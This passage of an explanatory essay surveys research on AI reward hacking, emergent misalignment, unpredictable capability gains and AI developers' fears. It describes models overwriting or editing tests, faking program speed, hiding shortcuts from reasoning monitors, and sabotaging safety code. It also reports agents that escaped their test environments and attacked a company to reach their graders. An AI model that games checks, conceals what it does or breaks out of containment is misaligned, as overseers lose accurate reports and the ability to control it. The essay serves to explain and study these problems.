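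It is debatable whether a network that plays a video game has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so they claim only that the agent acted as though it wanted to go right. Even that is a simplification, because the part of the system that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location.

### Language models that cheat on tests

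Developers want coding models to write correct code, but they train them largely on whether the code passes tests. In *Steering RL training*, researchers gave a small language model programming problems and let it earn credit either by solving them or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In every training run, the model learned to overwrite the function within about 100 steps, and in later evaluation it did so 79% of the time.

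Large commercial models do similar things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked for a very fast program. To check o3's work, the scoring software had already worked out the correct answer. o3 wrote a program that found and returned this answer and also stopped the software from timing it properly, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

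o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of METR's tasks. On a set of harder research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which is about 30% of the time. METR thinks this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the harder set. People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the same sort of way.

The models got no reward in METR's tests, which METR scored only for its own information. METR attributes the cheating to a habit carried over from training, where cheating earned reward. If so, both gaps are involved, because faulty tests rewarded cheating in training and the models learned "make the test pass" as the CoinRun agent learned "go right".

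The boat agent knew nothing about races, so it could not have known that it was meant to finish one. A better understanding of people's intentions does not always prevent such mistakes, although it was reasonable to hope that it would. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program was in line with what the user wanted, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect that a system can understand what people want without acting on it.

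*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without anyone having to judge each case. The researchers altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks adapted from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a comparable set based on short puzzles. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

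GPT-5's 76% rate comes from tasks where cheating was the only way to succeed, so it doesn't show that the model cheats on most of its ordinary work. Rates are usually much lower when honest success is possible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that 13 models cheated in between 0% and 13.9% of cases, and two Claude models did not cheat at all.

The highest rate in that study was for a DeepSeek model that had learned to reason through extensive trial and error. A related model without that training cheated 0.6% of the time. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training. The training raised the rate of cheating by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in other tasks. This fits METR's explanation,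 because much of the training consists of coding problems.

The other tasks show that the problem doesn't only affect programmers. In one, a model working in customer service was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues checked whether it sent the link less often to angry customers. In another, a model sorted a user's emails, and they checked whether it hid one that recommended replacing it with a better assistant. Every model they tested exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings.

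### What has reduced the cheating

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but the effect varies by model and task. On one set of impossible puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when researchers gave it loose instructions, and 1% when they told it to stop and report any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Instructions made less difference on the realistic tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with the looser instructions and 54% with the stricter ones. When METR added various instructions not to cheat to one difficult task, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its runs.

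Giving models an honest alternative to cheating was more effective on the realistic tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for human review, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but made the models worse at honest work. Letting them read the tests but not change them was a reasonable compromise, although a model could still write code that recognised a particular test.

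Developers can also close the loopholes. Fairly simple changes to the test environment in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut cheating by 87.7%.

Models may keep looking for a loophole after it has been closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems after removing the answers from the computer and cutting it off from the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers could be found.

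An August 2026 study, *Why do models task game*, asked a DeepSeek model to make a web page load faster without changing how it looked. The model knew that the page's appearance would not be checked automatically. In one run it twice undid changes that spoiled the page, but eventually spoiled it anyway and submitted the work as a success. It behaved like this in only 2 of 77 runs. The study found that the model's beliefs about whether anyone would check its work affected whether it cheated, so the cheating was not a fixed reflex.

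### Google's accidental penalty

In 2025 OpenAI researchers tried to stop models from learning to cheat by penalising cheating during training. *CoT Monitoring* describes how they had one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating and made its assessment part of the reward. Light pressure of this kind produced a more capable and better-behaved agent. METR, however, reads the results as a warning, because stronger pressure sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect.

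Google's accidental penalty for taking shortcuts, which reached a model's written reasoning during a small training run, seems to have had a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three measurements, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

- Talk of such shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of its answers that go with taking shortcuts became 26% more common.
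- The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure alone would have suggested that the penalty was working well. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end. The number of shortcuts it did not mention would then have risen from 112 to about 459.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run. That run was not part of any model Google released, and even at the end of it the model mentioned most of its shortcuts.

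### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Programmers are used to software that does something they didn't intend, and many would call reward hacking a bug. On this view, developers should find the fault, fix it and test again, as they would with any other bug.

There are good reasons to see these failures as ordinary bugs. The designers of the boat experiment chose a bad score, much as the programmer of a spam filter might choose a bad rule. o3 got its impossible speeds by exploiting weaknesses in METR's scoring software, which METR could repair. Closing loopholes reduces cheating, and moving a few coins teaches an agent to look for coins. Ordinary bugs can still do harm, as one did to Knight Capital's shareholders, but people have decades of experience in dealing with them.

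The comparison works less well when nothing in the code is wrong. A programmer can delete a bad rule from a hand-written spam filter. In CoinRun, the training code worked and the reward was what the researchers wanted. The error was in what the agent had learned, which was spread across its parameters, and the researchers could correct it only by changing the levels and retraining.

Checking every training example may not be enough to prevent cheating. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers trained a model on answers with all the cheating removed, and it still became more likely to cheat. The likely cause was the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the reasoning mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. Training on it seems to have taught the model to think about tests.

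A repair to a learned system can also have unintended effects. Developers often keep training stable by adding a penalty for changing the model too much. Unlike Google's penalty, this one has nothing to do with cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with it still learned to cheat, but they wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly.

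Repairs to written programs often cause new faults too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a fault in a payroll program stays the same until somebody fixes it, whereas training keeps searching for whatever scores well, including ways around the repair. The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw this happen while using simulated evolution to breed programs that copied themselves. He tested each new variant separately and deleted any that had become faster at copying. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test look like their normal surroundings, some evolved to behave partly at random, so they sometimes passed by luck and copied quickly afterwards.

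Computer security is probably a closer comparison than ordinary debugging. Attackers also search for ways around each repair, and security engineers do not expect this to end, though they manage the danger well enough for most people to bank online. They can generally check that a repair has worked by trying the old attack again. But when a developer trains a model not to cheat and then sees no cheating, the model may have stopped, or it may have learned to cheat less visibly. METR therefore recommends repairing the scoring software when a model exploits it, rather than punishing the model.

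METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 fairly harmless, because the models described what they were doing and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more worried about work that is hard to check. It is easy to time a program but much harder to tell whether AI safety research is sound, and companies increasingly want AI to do that research too. There are also reasons to take the cheating itself more seriously than METR did, including experiments in which models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways, and an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how a test was scored.

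## From 2020: abilities and behaviour that nobody planned

Language models surprised their makers even when training went as intended. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Both were trained only to predict the next word. But GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers or unscramble a word after seeing a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had set out to teach it either skill.

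### A forecastable loss and unforeseen skills

Developers can forecast quite accurately how good a model will be at prediction itself. They measure this by the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more computation on training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this formula for the curve:

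loss = *a* × C^*b* + *c*

C is the amount of computation, and *b* is negative, so the first part shrinks as C grows. The last part, *c*, is the loss that no amount of training can remove, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what somebody will write next. Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is −0.1 and *c* is 1.

C of 1: loss = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.00

C of 100: loss = 2 × 0.63 + 1 = 2.26

C of 10,000: loss = 2 × 0.40 + 1 = 1.80

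A developer can train only the small models, work out *a*, *b* and *c* from them, and calculate the last line in advance. OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

The loss is an average over every kind of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic. A model can therefore go from very bad to good at arithmetic with hardly any effect on the average. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, so a plot of their scores would have shown a flat line near zero. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model got 80%.

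In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its makers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the changes they had proposed, and it did better than chance. GPT-3's makers had not been able to tell whether the skill required a different design or only a larger model.

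A model can also have a skill for years before anyone finds it. By 2022 researchers had found that GPT-3 reasoned better if the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step", which Communications of the ACM compared to a magical incantation. In 2023 the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave a GPT model a short program for calculating the 83rd Fibonacci number. According to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, the model worked out the program's output correctly, but gave a wrong answer when he asked for the number directly.

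### The reply that the jumps come from the measure

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model must get all 10 steps of a task right to score, and a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Its chance of a correct answer is then its accuracy on a single step raised to the tenth power.

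| Accuracy on one step | Average steps right out of 10 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gently, while the right-hand column goes from near failure to near success. Both describe the same models.

Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that gets each step right half the time would get a ten-step answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it would usually score zero, and a researcher would conclude that it lacked the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more addition and multiplication problems, even the small ones did better than chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent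 abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two measures. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice was the right option. They also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in simple image networks by setting a strict enough pass mark.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about this. The paper itself is more careful, and states that it should not be read as claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring could hide gradual progress, but they thought this was at best a partial explanation, because some jumps occur in tasks that don't involve a series of steps.

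Later work gives them some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two large exams by the probability they gave to the right option, which allows partial credit. Performance was still flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then it began to rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several gradual measures at once. Some of the jumps are probably real, but the reply explains a large share of the famous ones, including arithmetic.

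### What a smooth curve leaves unknown

The reply matters less for fear than it may seem to, because many real tasks fail if any part is wrong. A bank transfer with one wrong digit out of ten goes to the wrong account or fails. Someone who needs ten steps to break into a computer gains little from completing nine. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 90%, and the computer's owners will experience that as a sudden change.

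Researchers also can't plot a smooth curve for a skill unless they have thought of it and built a test for it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can ask a language model about anything, so its makers may not know it is competent in a whole area until somebody happens to ask. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any subject they liked.

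A more serious example came from computer security in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "strikingly capable" at security tasks. Anthropic limited access so that selected organisations could repair their software first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on security, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) doubts this and suggests that the training was deliberate. Outsiders can't settle the matter without Anthropic's training records. Even if the skill was unplanned, it isn't very strange, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program.

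### Forecasting an ability before it appears

OpenAI had some early success at forecasting a skill as well as the loss. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted how often it would solve problems in a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

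Success of this kind seems to depend heavily on the task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that models improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models got better at prediction, fluctuated, rose suddenly or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered, as scores on one test of common sense followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's.

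Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30. It is marked right if the three wrong options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong if they get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the need to predict this spread as the main obstacle to forecasting scores.

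Some newer methods try to detect an ability before it shows in ordinary tests. Barez and colleagues describe one that trains small models further on the relevant task, so that the ability appears at a smaller size than usual. Researchers can then predict whether it will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This is useful, but developers sometimes make larger jumps than that. The full GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation to train as the 13-billion-parameter version, and it scored 80% on three-digit addition, compared with 8% for the smaller model.

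Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside models during training for early signs of one ability, copying a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability will predict "Okafor" the next time "Mrs" appears. To do this, a model first needs a component that attends to the previous word. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point, and they acquired the ability between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The component typically formed 975 steps before the ability did, or about 15% of the training run, while watching the loss gave only 50 steps' notice.

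Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 models of a different width, and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But in a third language, where attending to the previous word was useful for other reasons, the component also formed in 10 models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy, so the rule gave a false alarm for each. Adding a second sign to the rule, an early improvement in the models' behaviour, eliminated the false alarms. The method can therefore give warning of an ability whose inner workings researchers already understand, at least in small models. It can't yet be applied to breaking into computers or deceiving people, because nobody has identified the parts that make up those abilities.

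### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Training can produce unplanned behaviour as well as unplanned abilities. A model has something like a character, in that it tends to be polite or rude, honest or deceptive, across many subjects. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow programming task could change this character. *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026.

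Researchers took GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of a user asking for help with code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The user had not asked for insecure code. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or people.

The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored person might try. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans, admired Nazi leaders or encouraged the bored user to take old medicines. On eight questions picked for the main test, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. In the *Nature* version, they reported a rate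 of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model, so the problem doesn't seem to fade as models improve.

A model trained on secure code answered the questions normally, so further training on code does not in itself damage a model. Another model was trained on exactly the same insecure code, but the requests were changed so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That model showed almost no misalignment on the main questions. Flawed code alone therefore cannot cause the effect, which depended on whether writing the code betrayed the user.

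The researchers also checked whether the training had merely weakened the insecure-code model's habit of refusing harmful requests. The model still refused most of them, far more than a model trained to comply did, but it also volunteered harmful ideas when nobody had asked for any.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found the effect of the 6,000 training examples by accident. Before publishing, they showed other AI safety researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

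### The persona explanation

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many writers and characters, including criminals and villains. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that the other characters, or personas, remain in the model, and that training on insecure code strengthens a bad one rather than creating a new one.

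A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few thousand examples could be more than enough. Suppose the odds that the model will answer as a malicious assistant rather than a helpful one start at 1 to 999. Suppose also that a helpful assistant would leave a flaw it doesn't mention in 1% of its code, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed example is 50 times as likely to come from a malicious assistant, so it multiplies the odds by 50.

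after two examples = 2,500 to 999, or about 71% malicious

after three examples = 125,000 to 999, or about 99% malicious

If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, both assistants would supply it, so the odds don't change. Training adjusts parameters and does not literally do this calculation, but the calculation fits both the spread of the harm and its absence when the code was for a class.

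The examples would fit equally well with an assistant that was malicious about code and kind about everything else. Training on them doesn't distinguish that assistant from one that is malicious in general, just as the CoinRun agent's training didn't distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that general malice is easier for a model to learn than malice limited to code.

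Evidence from inside the models is fairly strong. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four openly available models before and after harmful training. The training had strengthened internal patterns linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened others linked to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers artificially strengthened single patterns in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting the patterns in a misaligned model brought its rate of misaligned answers back close to normal. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the patterns changed the behaviour.

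They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and people who do harm. That doesn't prove that a model trained without such stories would be immune. If the link holds, it fits Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in, but in an unexpected way. Developers included stories about villains in the training data, along with everything else they collected, but did not intend the assistant to act like one.

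Critics think the word "persona" oversimplifies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* calls the original description of a malicious persona vague. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of narrowly harmful material, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and then asked it about itself. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. The second group does not refute the persona account, since people also do harm while thinking well of themselves, but it does mean that developers can't rely on asking a model whether something has gone wrong.

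### When cheating on tests spreads

Betley and colleagues had to write bad examples on purpose, and a company is unlikely to train a model on such examples by mistake. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking, which companies do accidentally train into models, can lead to something similar.

Researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models, choosing ones where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to behave worse in tests that had nothing to do with getting code to pass, though nobody had trained it to. It became more willing to cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and it reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to help write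 code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary training to be a good conversational assistant only partly fixed this. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

The researchers had much more success when they told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting, for example because it would help them understand the tasks. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This resembles the security class in Betley's experiment, because a model that cheats with the user's permission has not learned to betray anyone. Anthropic said it had begun to use the technique in training Claude.

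The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary training because the extra documents made the model more likely to discover the cheats. The remedy is also incomplete. The model still cheats, so developers still have to fix their tests, and the remedy requires them to guess in advance which bad behaviour the tests might reward.

### Large effects from small changes

Setting the learned spam filter's parameter for "regards" to zero would affect only messages containing that word. People expect most repairs to have limited effects like this, and engineers rely on that when they decide what to retest. But a language model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training it on code can change the advice it gives someone who is bored. A company that trained a model on new programming examples and then tested only its programming would have missed what Betley and colleagues found.

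This gives developers good reason to be uneasy, and it has little to do with machines wanting to survive. But people gained some control over the effect within months. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to make an emergently misaligned model behave normally again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), however, discusses a critique by Rao and colleagues, who argue that both the effect and its repair are less robust than published work suggests. In their experiments, repaired models seemed immune to further bad training, but the immunity disappeared once the safe and harmful answers were the same length.

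Repair also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Emergent misalignment was easy to notice once researchers questioned the model, because it openly praised Nazis. Developers can now easily put the same questions to every new model. A change that appeared only in long tasks would be harder to notice. In Anthropic's experiment, chat training made the model polite in conversation again, but some of the misbehaviour continued in long tasks.

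## From 2023: AI developers who say they are afraid

Many of the researchers who found these problems work for the companies that build the models. Until 2023 most of them discussed their worries in technical papers or with each other. Since then, some of the best-known people in the field have told the public that they are afraid of what they make.

### Hinton, Amodei and Clark

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three makers of AlexNet, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had assumed that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 years away, until the new language models changed his mind. One reason was that developers can combine the parameter changes from many copies of a model, so that each copy gains what the others learned. Someone who spends a year learning Greek can't pass it on to a friend so directly.

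Hinton mainly feared that people would be unable to correct an AI more intelligent than they are. He knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. Like Turing's in 1951, his argument needed a reason why a more intelligent machine would resist control, and Omohundro and Bostrom had suggested some since then.

Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no reasons and no probability. People could sign it because they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, or because they feared losing control of the AI itself, so it shows little about what a particular signatory was afraid of.

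In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed, and right to be, when they learn that developers don't understand how their own AI creations work. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which seems an exaggeration, since people took aspirin for 70 years before anyone could explain how it worked. He also thought that developers who can't see how a model makes its choices can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

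Amodei acknowledged that nobody at the time had solid evidence from real-world use that models deceived people or sought power, and he sympathised with people who found the theoretical arguments "laughably unconvincing". He blamed the lack of evidence partly on the opacity of models, because researchers could not catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That may be true, but opacity would also prevent researchers from confirming that a model had no such thoughts.

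Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, was more hopeful in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025). He said researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, which they can't do with a brain, so the problem is finding the right way to study the record. Amodei was also hopeful, betting that within five to ten years people would be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models. But he feared that such models might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the diagnostic tools were ready.

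Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, spoke about his own fear of AI at a conference in October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he described a child who sees a frightening shape in the dark, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find a real creature. He called himself "deeply afraid", but also optimistic that people could make AI work for them.

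By calling AI a creature, Clark assumed much of what he wanted to show, but his reasons don't depend on that image. He said it made no difference to him whether a model was self-aware or only acted as if it were. He was scared because nobody could fully explain or predict its behavior. He and Amodei had written OpenAI's 2016 account of the boat that went round in circles, and he saw no real difference between that boat and a language model pursuing a confusing reward for being helpful. He also worried that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and he could not rule out that a later system would want a say in how its successor turned out.

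### The July 2026 incident and Coxon's resignation

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environments meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the attackers were trying to reach the software that would grade them, and none alerted a person. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

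Nobody was hurt, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*, and OpenAI had left its safeguards "intentionally not enabled" for the test, so the incident doesn't show what the agents would have done with the usual safeguards on. But the victim was a real company, which makes it harder to repeat Amodei's 2025 concession that the evidence came only from artificial experiments.

*An Alien Mind*, the essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki worried about monitoring written reasoning, came out on 6 September. It covers all three kinds of control. On foresight, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. On understanding, he compared his field to neuroscience, because researchers can explain small mechanisms but not how the whole system behaves. On correction, he expected some agents to pursue objectives of their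 own and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people.

Pachocki also drew a lesson about generalisation from the July incident. The agents had kept to the limit against manipulating people into giving them access, but they broke others that were equally in the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer.

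Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's reasons were mostly about whether developers could correct AI systems. He told NPR that the systems were improving very quickly, that nobody yet knew how to control them safely, and that developers might not find out in time if they kept racing. He also told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that models could now detect when someone was testing them, which makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected the pressure to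 race would eventually lead it to cut corners. His charge that neither company acts responsibly is therefore about the decision to race, not a particular lapse by Anthropic.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to want what people want), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though this is a personal estimate. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that public replies like Hubinger's explain why Coxon's posts spread so much further than earlier resignations, when companies had mostly stayed silent.

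Within days, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was the July incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers. The second was that AI had been helping to build AI much faster since about the summer. OpenAI had just reported that its research staff used 3.1 days of work by agents for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That figure measures effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a person's.

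In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in a pause. He wrote that models were then so weak that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026 if they had time. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that development should be slower than it could be. About 1,337 employees of AI companies also asked the American government to help control the pace of development, according to Clark's newsletter.

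In April 2025, Amodei worried mainly that developers could not see inside their models. By September 2026, he and others worried mainly that events would move too fast for people to respond, much as Wiener had worried in 1960.

### What other experts think

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. To find out why such estimates differ, Field asked 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

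Certain answers tended to go together. Some respondents saw AI as a "controllable tool". They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could turn off a system that misbehaved, and considered the talk of catastrophe overstated. Others saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are the average scores for four of the statements:

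| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups differ least about whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves, and much more about whether people could still turn such systems off. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

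Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" it, but others had heard of it without knowing much about it.) Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

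Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Scepticism could also be the reason they don't know them, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause, though a few pages may not be enough to change anyone's mind. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

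The sample is small and self-selected. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. The safety researchers' average scores are consistent with only about seven of them answering, in which case one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise the average by 0.57.

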